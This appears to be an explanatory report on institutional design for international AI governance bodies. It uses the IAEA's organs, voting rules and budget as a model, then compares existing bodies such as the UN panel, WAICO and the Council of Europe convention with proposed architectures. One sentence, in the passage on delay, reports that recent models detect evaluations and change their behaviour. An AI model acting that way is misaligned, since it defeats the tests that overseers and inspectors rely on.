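# How institutional structure affects the performance of international bodies for advanced AI

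## What an international body consists of and how its performance is judged

An international organisation is a standing institution that states create by agreement, with its own organs and usually its own staff. Governments, the United Nations and researchers have proposed such organisations for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Some would assess risks, some would set rules, and some would check that states and companies stay within agreed limits. Most proposals involve several bodies, or one body whose organs hold separate powers. Drafters must decide how many bodies there will be, what each may do and how each makes decisions. Those choices affect how quickly the bodies act, whose interests their decisions serve, and whether the bodies cooperate or obstruct each other.

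The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a useful example because it has all the parts that a large international organisation normally has. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

### The parts of the IAEA

A founding agreement sets out an organisation's mandate (the tasks and powers that the member states give it), creates its organs (the parts with powers of their own) and fixes how they vote. The IAEA's founding agreement, its Statute, provides for an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a secretariat, which is the permanent staff and its head. In the table, the seats, terms and votes come from the Statute, the staff numbers from the IAEA's profile of itself, and the membership count from allAfrica's *Southern Africa*, a news report on the assembly's session of September 2026.

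| Organ | Size | Who sits in it | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Conference (assembly) | 182 states | Every member, with one vote each | Simple majority of those voting; two-thirds on money, amendments and suspensions |
| Board of Governors (council) | 35 states | 13 that the outgoing Board designates for one year, chiefly for their nuclear technology; 22 that the Conference elects for two years | Simple majority of those voting; two-thirds on the size of the budget |
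| Secretariat | About 2,500 staff | A Director General with a four-year term, six deputies, and staff from more than 100 countries | None; the Director General answers to the Board |

The IAEA's General Conference, an assembly of 182 states, meets only once a year, so it cannot run the Agency from day to day. It may discuss any matter within the Statute and make recommendations, but the Board has the authority to carry out the Agency's functions. The Board generally meets five times a year, as the IAEA told prospective staff in 2015, and more often when needed. The two organs also check each other. The Board appoints the Director General with the Conference's approval. It also proposes the budget, which the Conference can approve or return with recommendations but cannot replace with its own.

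Seats on the Board are therefore valuable, and states argue over them. When the Board designated members in June 2026, the European Union acknowledged the legal basis for the decision but objected that Russia, one of those designated, was violating the territorial integrity of another IAEA member state (EEAS, 2026).

Expert committees do the technical groundwork. The Union of International Associations, in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, lists standing groups on the safety of nuclear installations, radiation, transport and waste. Specialists in these groups review draft safety standards, but the Board then decides whether the Agency will publish them.

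When inspectors suspect a breach, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it and informs all members and the UN. If the state still does nothing, the Board can cut off technical assistance, and the Conference can suspend the state's membership rights, but only by a two-thirds vote and on the Board's recommendation. Designers sometimes call this a multilayer arrangement, meaning that bodies or organs at different levels must act together to reach or carry out a decision. Each layer checks the one below it, and a case can stop at any layer.

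An international body's members fund it, and its formal mandate can be much larger than what they pay for. At the IAEA, the Director General drafts the budget, the Board submits it to the Conference, and the Conference votes on it. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to verification. The Secretariat had asked for an increase in line with prices, but the member states held the budget flat, a cut of 3.8 per cent a year against the request. Total planned resources are €759 million, but €187.6 million of that is for activities that will go ahead only if individual donors offer to pay.

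### Pooling and delegation

Every arrangement of international bodies for advanced AI involves choosing the number of bodies, their mandates and their decision rules. A decision rule specifies what share of votes, and whose votes, a body needs to adopt a proposal. These rules range from a simple majority to consensus, where a body adopts a text without a vote if no member objects, so any member can block it.

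When states agree to accept majority decisions, they give up their individual vetoes, which political scientists call pooling. In September 2026, for example, the IAEA's Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its inspection obligations. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The resolution passed even though Russia and China, two of the most powerful states on the Board, voted against it.

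States delegate when they give a secretariat, a court or an expert body authority to act on its own. For example, IAEA inspectors do not need a vote of the members before each visit. At sites where the Statute's inspection rules apply, they are entitled to see places, records and people at all times, and the Statute forbids them to take instructions from any government.

Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, scored 72 organisations on delegation and pooling as of 2010 and found practically no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). In the International Maritime Organization, which writes the rules for shipping, states decide by simple majority, but the staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. The Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, is nearly the reverse. Its secretariat drafts legislation, prepares the budget and can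 take member states to court, while the governments keep their vetoes over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation scored zero on both.

A state that delegates risks staff pursuing their own agenda, while a state that pools risks losing a vote on something it cares about. This probably explains why, in the study, organisations that cover a broad range of subjects tend to have more delegation but less pooling. Governments hold on to the veto more firmly when a body can affect more areas of domestic politics. The data cover only one year, so they cannot prove the cause, but they suggest that the choices of scope, delegation and pooling are linked. Governments would be less likely to accept majority voting in an AI body whose mandate covered security, trade and employment than in one that did a single technical job.

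### Delay, capture and coordination

Judging whether a design works requires observable outcomes. Delay is the simplest to measure because it requires only dates. It is the time from when someone brings a problem to a body until the body's decision takes effect. It also helps to record the date of adoption, because a body can decide quickly and then wait years for its members to ratify the decision.

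Each attempt to enlarge the IAEA's Board has taken longer than the one before. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the negotiations through the Agency's archives. States began negotiating the first enlargement in 1960 and had it in force by 1963. The second took from 1968 to 1973. Talks on the third began in 1977, and the Conference adopted an amendment in 1999, but it was still not in force in 2026. According to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*, the amendment would expand the Board from 35 seats to 43 once two-thirds of all members, or 122 of 182, accept it. The members must also agree on a list that places every state in a regional group, and they have not yet done so.

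The basic rule for amending the Statute was the same throughout the series. In 1973, the support of two-thirds of the Conference and two-thirds of the membership was enough. But in the late 1970s many members wanted unanimity before they would act, and Mayhew records that Senegal reminded them in 1978 that the previous enlargement had been decided by a vote. A good part of the delay therefore came from how the members chose to use the rule, which a designer who looks only at the written threshold will miss.

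A body's measured speed also depends on the starting date. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates the Board's finding of non-compliance to 12 June 2025, fifteen months before the vote to report Iran. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, which makes the gap three months. Anyone comparing the speed of two bodies should choose the starting event before looking at the numbers.

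Capture is harder to detect. It occurs when a body's decisions consistently favour a state, a firm or the body's own staff, against its stated purpose. A single odd decision may be a mistake or a compromise, and losing a fair vote is not evidence of capture either, so one needs to compare a series of decisions with a benchmark. The technical staff's recommendations can serve as that benchmark, unless the staff are themselves the suspected party. If the council often departs from the recommendations and the departures keep favouring the same party, this may indicate capture. Another test is to compare how the body treated a powerful state and a weak one in similar cases. For a company, one can compare the adopted rule with the text its lobbyists submitted.

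The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on the Board for states with nuclear technology, an open and deliberate advantage meant to ensure that they take part. Mayhew found that in the debates of the late 1960s the United States itself described these designated seats as "11 de facto permanent members", and industrialised countries later resisted most attempts to enlarge the Board. Only the record of the Board's decisions on inspections can show whether this advantage biases those decisions.

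Coordination is the degree to which bodies and states act consistently, without gaps, contradictions or needless duplication. Evaluators can measure it roughly by counting the tasks that two bodies both perform, the tasks that no body performs, the rules that a state cannot obey at the same time, and the share of members that carry out a common decision. For instance, the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO) both help countries treat cancer with radiation. In its budget document, the IAEA credits their joint work on managing radiotherapy equipment with keeping the two from answering the same needs twice. This is the IAEA's own account. To check it, an outside evaluator would go through the requests from member states and record whether the IAEA, the WHO, both or neither answered each one.

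### Decisions, results and legitimacy

None of these measures shows whether an organisation achieves what its founders wanted. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an organisation's internal processes, the decisions they produce (its output), and whether those decisions bring about the intended change in the world (its effectiveness). The paper measures only output, for 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011. Because some bodies adopt hundreds of decisions a year and others very few, it compares yearly growth in each organisation's output instead of raw totals.

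Counting decisions makes very different organisations comparable, but it gives a minor budget resolution the same weight as a landmark treaty. It can also understate the performance of bodies that delegate, because a secretariat that handles routine matters leaves its council with less to decide. Sommerer and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

The Iran vote shows how much output and effectiveness can differ. It succeeded as output because a large majority reached a clear decision. It was meant to get inspectors back in so that the Agency could account for Iran's nuclear material, but Iran replied that it would accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. The Arms Control Association thought the Security Council was unlikely to act, because Russia and China hold vetoes there. Output is still worth measuring. A body that cannot reach decisions has little chance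 of being effective, so persistent deadlock is an early warning.

A third criterion is legitimacy, which a body can lack even if it is quick and effective. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which applies tests from political theory to AI governance, defines legitimacy by the reasons behind decisions. The people bound by a decision must be able to understand those reasons and reasonably accept them. Twelve IAEA members, for example, cannot stand for election to the Board, which applies the Statute, because they belong to no regional group. The Statute binds them like every other member, and they can hardly be expected to accept the explanation that no group has admitted them. The agency's inspections may still work well despite this problem.

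### Why the outcomes pull against each other

Suppose a body of 35 states, the size of the IAEA's Board, has to adopt a safety rule for AI developers, and each state has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting any given draft. The draft is almost certain to pass under a simple majority, but its chance falls to about 2.5 per cent (0.9 to the power of 35) if every state has a veto. Real governments improve their chances of agreement by bargaining and redrafting, but each round takes time.

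Suppose the majority writes a draft that exempts its own companies and puts the whole burden on three states. Under majority voting the three lose, and if this happens repeatedly, the majority has captured the body. A veto would protect them, but it would also let any one of the 35 states hold up every sensible draft, for good or bad reasons, and demand concessions in return for its consent. The veto therefore prevents one form of capture but allows a narrower one, and it delays all business, including business nobody was trying to abuse. The evidence from Sommerer and colleagues is consistent with this effect on speed, since more pooling went with more output over the long run.

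Delay would be a bigger problem for an AI body than it has been for the IAEA, because AI changes faster than nuclear material. The IAEA's 1956 Statute defines the most sensitive nuclear material by isotope, as plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233, and these substances are the same seventy years later. The drafters of an AI agreement would have to define their subject by computing power, capability or performance on some test, all of which shift. The leading developers release new models several times a year, whereas the IAEA's 1999 amendment had already been pending for twenty-three years when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Methods of inspection can also go out of date. Rost points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a test that was sound when a council approved it may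 mislead the inspectors who use it. If an AI body took fifteen months to move from finding to referral, it could easily be ruling on a system that its developer had already replaced.

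## The international AI bodies that exist and those that have been proposed

As of December 2026, no worldwide organisation can inspect AI developers the way the IAEA inspects nuclear sites, or order a developer to withdraw a system. Most existing bodies assess AI, discuss it or coordinate research. One treaty creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. China has led the founding of a new organisation, whose members are just starting to ratify its agreement.

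| Body | Members | Mandate | How it decides | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | The UN General Assembly approved the panel by majority vote | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members, with companies and civil society | Discuss AI policy and make national rules more compatible | It is a forum for discussion | None |
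| Network of AI safety institutes | Government institutes, mostly from the US and its partners | Test advanced models together and share methods | Voluntary cooperation | None |
| OECD | Mostly high-income states | Publish AI principles, policy data and incident counts | Mutual agreement of the members | None through its AI principles |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify, in Europe or outside it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | The parties consult periodically | Legal duties, which each state carries out in its own way |
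| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories | Cooperation, access and technical standards for civilian AI | Consensus, or failing that two-thirds of those present and voting | No compulsory arbitration |

### Science and discussion at the United Nations

On 26 August 2025, UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created separate bodies for the science and the politics of AI. Experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write assessments, which governments can use when they meet in the Global Dialogue. Secretary-General António Guterres launched the Dialogue that September with a speech, published as the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. He presented the Dialogue as a complement to the work of the OECD and the G7, so it has no authority over either.

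The General Assembly approved the 40-member panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over strong objections from the United States, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the panel alone. Majority voting prevented that, but it cannot make the United States cooperate, and the panel will presumably want information about systems that American companies build.

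### Safety institutes, the OECD and the Council of Europe

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. The United States convened the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Two months earlier, Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had listed its founders as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office, but not China. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a largely Chinese group of experts, criticizes how few countries take part in joint assessments of the most serious risks and set the procedures for them. That is a fair description of the network, though a small group of like-minded institutes can probably agree on a test faster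 than all 193 UN member states could.

The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, works mainly by publishing principles and data. Its AI Principles are legally non-binding recommendations. The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents, and the World Internet Conference report uses the monitor's data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of the rise may come from heavier press coverage.

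The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. It opened the Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and countries outside Europe can join (Council of Europe, 2024). When it opened, the United States, Britain and the EU signed it, but Russia and many large countries in Asia and the Middle East did not (Engadget, *The US, UK, EU and other major nations*). The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members.

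Researchers at GPPi, a Berlin think tank, note that the convention is legally binding, unlike the voluntary documents before it, and that negotiators had to make trade-offs to reach consensus. One effect is that the treaty has little institutional machinery. According to ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024), each state chooses its own measures for holding people accountable and providing remedies. The parties consult each other periodically in a conference, supported by the Council of Europe's existing staff. No dedicated organisation carries out the treaty, so a state can be legally bound without any inspector checking whether it has met its obligations.

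### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Among the new bodies, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) looks most like a traditional international organisation, with a founding agreement, a council, a secretariat and a headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) dates the signing to 16 July 2026 and gives the aim as AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister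 put the number of founders at 38.

The agreement enters into force only once three states have ratified it. China became the first founding member to approve it in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government followed with a decree that took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, a Russian news report, gives the same date for the agreement's entry into force. But China and Russia are only two states, so unless a third has also ratified the agreement, the date applies only to the Russian decree.

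A threshold of three lets an organisation start quickly. By contrast, the IAEA's 1999 amendment to enlarge its Board, which two-thirds of the members must accept, is still not in force. The drawback of a low threshold is that a few early members can make the first decisions, perhaps including the choice of staff and the rules of procedure, before most founders have a vote.

The voting rule makes this more serious, because a little under half of the members could decide for everyone. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, two-thirds of the WAICO council's members must attend for it to decide anything. The council first seeks consensus. If that fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20, and if all 20 vote, 14 votes are enough. (Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65 per cent of 20.) If all 38 signatories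 became members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough. The number needed would be lower still if some of those present abstained.

Magliveras also warns that if WAICO starts with three members, two would make a quorum and one vote could pass a decision. One vote would be enough only if the other state abstained and the council followed the usual practice of international organisations, which is not to count abstentions as votes. If both states voted and disagreed, the proposal would have half the votes and fail. The risk is narrower than Magliveras suggests, and the drafters could have removed it by requiring more ratifications.

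WAICO has a broad mandate but limited powers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these involves inspecting a developer. WAICO covers only civilian AI, leaving military uses to other forums such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

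The published agreement has other gaps. Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, notes that WAICO has no permanent, independent scientific body, although it intends to help align technical standards. Members settle disputes by consultation. With the council's approval, the organisation may accept money from states, companies and individuals, and the agreement does not limit any one donor's share. Each state has one vote, but Sytnik observes that this does not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. A state that supplies the building, much of the money and many of the experts could shape a proposal long before the council votes.

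No G7 or EU country has joined WAICO. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have also stayed out, even though they belong with China to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. Bangladesh chose observer status, and Singapore was still considering its invitation when Sytnik wrote. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, a technology alliance led by the United States. WAICO's agreement allows this, but the United States has drafted a warning that states which join the rival Chinese system may lose their place in the American one. If it carries out the threat, countries may have to choose a bloc, and common safety rules would be harder to agree on.

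Many governments are attracted by the practical benefits. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and a weather-warning system for 30 states. The UN can include every country in its discussions, but it has no chips or cloud computing of its own to provide.

### The initiatives of November 2026

Three political initiatives in November 2026 tried to move beyond discussion. The broadest came from Guterres on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados that the UN co-hosted. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

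By the close of the summit the request had shifted from finishing a framework within a year to starting talks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* quotes a call for member states to begin discussions on such a framework. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for the talks or the framework. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) describes some of the groundwork the summit was meant to help with, such as common terms, comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. The call does not specify who would provide oversight or whether the framework would be legally binding.

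French President Emmanuel Macron promoted a smaller coalition of governments and companies. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among those signatories. Two weeks later, in a video message to the Barbados summit, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

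The Paris Call has no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk. dpa-AFX reports that Macron nevertheless wants to make agreement with its principles a condition of market access. This would give companies a strong reason to sign, but someone would have to judge whether they had kept their word, which would be hard when the promise is to allow testing "where appropriate".

Britain's plan is the least developed. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. The compact is still to be negotiated. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

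One advantage of the G20 over the Paris group is that the United States, China, India and Russia are all members. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so any of those governments could weaken the text. It also has no permanent secretariat, so the compact would need another body to do the independent checks.

### Four bodies for eight tasks

Researchers had been designing more complete arrangements for several years before these initiatives. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identifies eight tasks: safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing advanced AI, giving countries access to it, setting standards, helping states apply the standards, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. It then groups these tasks into four possible institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

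A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to a common view of the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them, and might monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire advanced systems and give poorer countries access to them, much as Gavi does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would gather researchers and computing power in one programme.

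Ho and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in all four proposed bodies. The commission could become politicised, the governance organisation might not keep up with the technology, and the collaborative would distribute tools that people can also misuse. The safety project might fail to get access to companies' models, or might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. The paper also leaves open whether the four bodies should be new or grow out of existing ones, and whether grouping the tasks differently would work better.

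The eight tasks in Ho and colleagues' scheme still help show what is missing. The UN panel now does much of what the commission would have done. The safety institutes cover part of the research, and WAICO has promised help with access and standards. Governments control exports of advanced chips, but only nationally or in small groups. None of the international bodies monitors whether developers comply with agreed limits. In the scheme, only monitoring and the control of inputs clearly help to manage rivalry between states. Standards alone do not, because a government that distrusts its rival will want some proof that the rival is following them.

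### Certifying countries and restricting trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. This would avoid the expense and intrusion of monitoring every developer from one international office.

1. The member states agree on minimum standards for how a government must oversee AI developers.
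2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its regulator applies them to the companies on its territory.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and the work of its regulator. If they meet the standards, it certifies the whole jurisdiction.
4. Certified states ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions of goods whose supply chains embody AI. They can also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips and other inputs.
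5. The organisation can make these trade restrictions part of its own standards. A state that went on trading freely with uncertified countries would then risk losing its certificate.

Suppose a company in a country without a certificate sells diagnostic software to hospitals around the world. Under the scheme, hospitals in certified countries could no longer buy the software, and the company might also be unable to buy chips to train its next version. It could move abroad or press its government to meet the standards. Member countries would enforce the scheme at their borders, so the organisation would not have to fine anybody.

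The pressure this creates depends on who joins. If most large economies were certified, staying outside would be very costly. But if the United States and China led separate blocs, each with its own chips and customers, a country refused by one could trade with the other. The dispute over Kazakhstan's double membership suggests this is a realistic danger.

Customs officers would also have trouble applying the import ban. Software crosses borders without passing through a port, and a car may contain parts that an AI system helped to design without the finished product showing it. The scheme would probably need to start with a narrow list of products. Certification also covers a country's whole oversight system, so a regulator could pass its review and still miss one dangerous project.

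Publicity might secure some compliance without any ban. Jianyun Huang, a law researcher at Sun Yat-sen University, discusses the International Civil Aviation Organization in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). States that depart from its standards only have to notify it of the differences, and adoption is nearly universal. But airlines need other countries to let their aircraft land, which gives governments a strong reason to follow common rules. An AI company can reach foreign customers over the internet, so its government would face much less of that pressure.

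### A plan built on chips

Belfield also proposes certification, but uses it to control access to advanced chips, which are easier to trace. The plan is dated September 2024, though Belfield posted it online in July 2025. It has four institutions that build on one another. National regulators supervise the largest training runs. An International AI Agency makes their rules consistent and checks that they apply them. A Secure Chips Agreement allows advanced chips to go only to countries whose regulation the agency has certified. Finally, the United States and its allies run a joint public-private project to train the most advanced models.

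National regulators would pay special attention to any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A company would notify its government before such a run, and might later have to submit a risk assessment and wait for approval. Auditors could look for unreported runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

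Chips suit this kind of control because so few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, while goods under nuclear export controls each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An agreement among a few chip-producing countries could therefore put pressure on every other country that wants to train large models. It would also give the producing countries great power over the rest, so importing countries may not accept the agreement as a neutral safety measure.

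The plan assumes, as Belfield states, that better AI will continue to need more computing power. If algorithms improved enough, the case for all four institutions would be much weaker. Ho and colleagues gave some reason for caution in 2023, citing estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Belfield also expects the threshold for scrutiny to rise over time so that it catches only the largest systems. A capability that once required a supervised training run could therefore come within reach of many more developers, whose runs would fall below the threshold. The agency would then have to watch for dangerous capabilities as well as large runs.

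Both the agency and the joint project would start with allies. The agency would grow out of the network of safety institutes, which began among the United States and its partners, and the plan for the joint project puts agreements with adversaries last. This order is probably quicker, but China would then be joining a system whose tests and chip rules others had already written.

### One platform under the United Nations

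The World Internet Conference report, dated November 2025 and posted to a research archive a year later, takes nearly the opposite approach. It proposes a single UN platform, with a mandate from the General Assembly, to bring together the work that UNESCO now does on AI ethics, the International Telecommunication Union on technical standards, and the Human Rights Council on privacy and digital rights. The first step would be a mechanism to align their agendas. Later, the platform would set standards itself and have some authority to oversee how states carry them out, and international conventions would gradually add legal duties.

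The report matches the level of discussion to the risk. Experts would handle routine matters, specialised organisations would handle risks in their own sectors, and national representatives or heads of government would meet about the gravest dangers. The UN scientific panel would help identify and classify risks early. This is a sensible way to keep minor questions away from busy ministers, as long as somebody has clear authority to escalate a case.

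An appendix to the report lists 25 mechanisms, from shared safety tests to arbitration. One is an emergency procedure that could halt a model's deployment or suspend a risky experiment. The appendix also calls for decisions by consensus, which conflicts with the emergency procedure unless states authorize a smaller group to act in an emergency. The report does not name such a group.

Huang's post on Völkerrechtsblog is more specific about structure. Published eight days after the signing in Shanghai, it uses the name WAICO but describes a far stronger organisation than the one 38 states have signed up to. Huang's version could make binding safety rules and monitor compliance. States would first agree on a general convention and then add protocols as consensus grew. One subsidiary body would manage shared computing power and another would evaluate advanced models. Each would have its own voting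 rule and answer to a central council. Permanent committees of specialists would supply expertise, and a civil society council would give companies and affected communities a formal role alongside governments.

### Many overlapping institutions

All these designs require governments to accept a common plan. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), doubted that governments would. They expected a regime complex, a group of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. In their view, AI affects too many fields, and the major powers disagree too much, for one organisation to govern all of it.

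Events since then mostly fit their forecast. The UN created its panel over American objections, WAICO began without the G7, and neither the United States nor China joined the first group of Paris signatories. States might still achieve more than a regime complex, because rivalry does not always prevent a common institution. The IAEA was founded during the Cold War with both superpowers as members. Researchers still disagree about whether AI governance should be more centralised. Two draft treaties on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would require considerably more than any existing body can do.

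The table compares the proposed architectures. Most specify what the bodies should do in much more detail than how states would vote in them.

| Proposal | Bodies | Mandates | Decision rule | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Four | Expert assessment; standards and possibly monitoring; access to AI; safety research | Expert consensus in the commission; no general voting rule in the outline | Whether to create new bodies or adapt old ones, and how to persuade states to join |
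| Trager and colleagues | One, working with national regulators | Certify countries, while members restrict trade with uncertified ones | No fixed threshold for granting or withdrawing a certificate | Which goods count as embodying AI, and what happens if large economies stay out |
| Belfield | Four, including national regulators | Regulate training; certify regulation; control chips; build advanced models jointly | None in the plan's outline | When and on what terms rival powers would join |
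| World Internet Conference | One UN platform that coordinates existing agencies | Coordination, standards, oversight and emergency response | Consensus | Who could order an emergency halt if states disagreed |
| Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog | One organisation with committees and two subsidiary bodies | Binding standards, monitoring, shared computing and model evaluation | A separate rule in each protocol | The voting thresholds, and how to bring in the leading AI powers |
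| Klein and Patrick | Many, with no central body | Each institution keeps its own subject | Each institution keeps its own rule | Who settles contradictions and fills the gaps |

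## Choosing how many bodies to have

Proposals for governing AI range from a single organisation to a loose collection of bodies with nobody in charge. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to the history of trade, environmental and security agreements for evidence on which works better. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of issues. Trade is highly centralised because most of its worldwide rules fall under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas environmental protection is highly decentralised, with hundreds of separate agreements.

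The paper weighs six considerations. Political power and cheaper participation favour a central body. Slowness and the difficulty of combining strict rules with a wide membership count against one. Forum shopping and policy coordination can favour either side, depending on the design. The historical cases used to support these points vary a good deal in strength.

### Power and cost

A central body can put more pressure on states and other organisations than several separate bodies can. Cihon and colleagues' main example is the WTO, whose members must normally offer every other member the same tariff terms. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. The UN Environment Programme lacks this influence. Overlapping environmental treaties do not have to defer to it, and for years the ozone treaty encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate.

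The WTO has influence beyond its own subject, but centralisation may not be the reason. Its dispute system lets a state that wins a case put tariffs on the loser. The system also had the backing of the United States, and Cihon and colleagues concede that the WTO may simply have given American power an institutional form. When that backing weakened, the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear appeals. After that, a losing government could stall a case by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. A single AI body without American and Chinese support would probably be weak even if it had no competitors.

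The evidence that separate bodies take up more money and staff time is more convincing. Lawyers speak of "treaty congestion" in environmental policy, where governments travel to separate meetings, file separate reports and fund separate secretariats. If six AI bodies each held three one-week meetings a year, a government sending two specialists to each meeting would need 36 person-weeks for attendance alone, most of one person's working year. A large foreign ministry could manage this, but a small one would skip meetings, as would most charities and campaign groups. The bodies would also compete with each other, and with companies, for the same few machine-learning experts.

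Much of the burden that multiple bodies place on their members comes from the number of meetings and forms, which designers can reduce without merging the bodies. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous chemicals and waste are legally separate, but they share a secretariat and hold their conferences back to back. A single organisation with thirty committees could easily create more work for its members than these three conventions do.

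### How long it takes to set up a body

Cihon and colleagues warn that states may take years to set up a central institution, and that the technology will have advanced by then. They cite three negotiations as evidence. The table uses their figures for the number of parties in the trade talks and the time needed to reach agreement.

| Negotiation | Parties | Time to reach agreement | From agreement to taking effect | Result |
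|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GATT tariff talks, 1947 | 19 countries | 8 months | 2 months, provisionally | Tariffs cut by 26% |
| Uruguay Round, 1986–1994 | 125 | 91 months | About 8 months | Tariffs cut by 38%, new rules on services and patents, and the WTO itself |
| Kyoto Protocol | More than 150 | 3 years | A little over 7 years | Emission limits for industrialised countries |

Historians usually count 23 founding members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO. Cihon and colleagues say the last stage of the Kyoto Protocol took eight years, but governments adopted it in December 1997 and it took effect in February 2005, just over seven years later.

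The Uruguay Round had between six and seven times as many parties as the 1947 trade negotiations and took about eleven times as long. The agenda also grew, so these two cases alone cannot show how much of the extra time came from having more members rather than more subjects. In 1947 governments mostly bargained over tariffs on goods, product by product. The Uruguay Round added farming, textiles, services, patents and a new court-like system for disputes, and members had to accept nearly all of it as one package.

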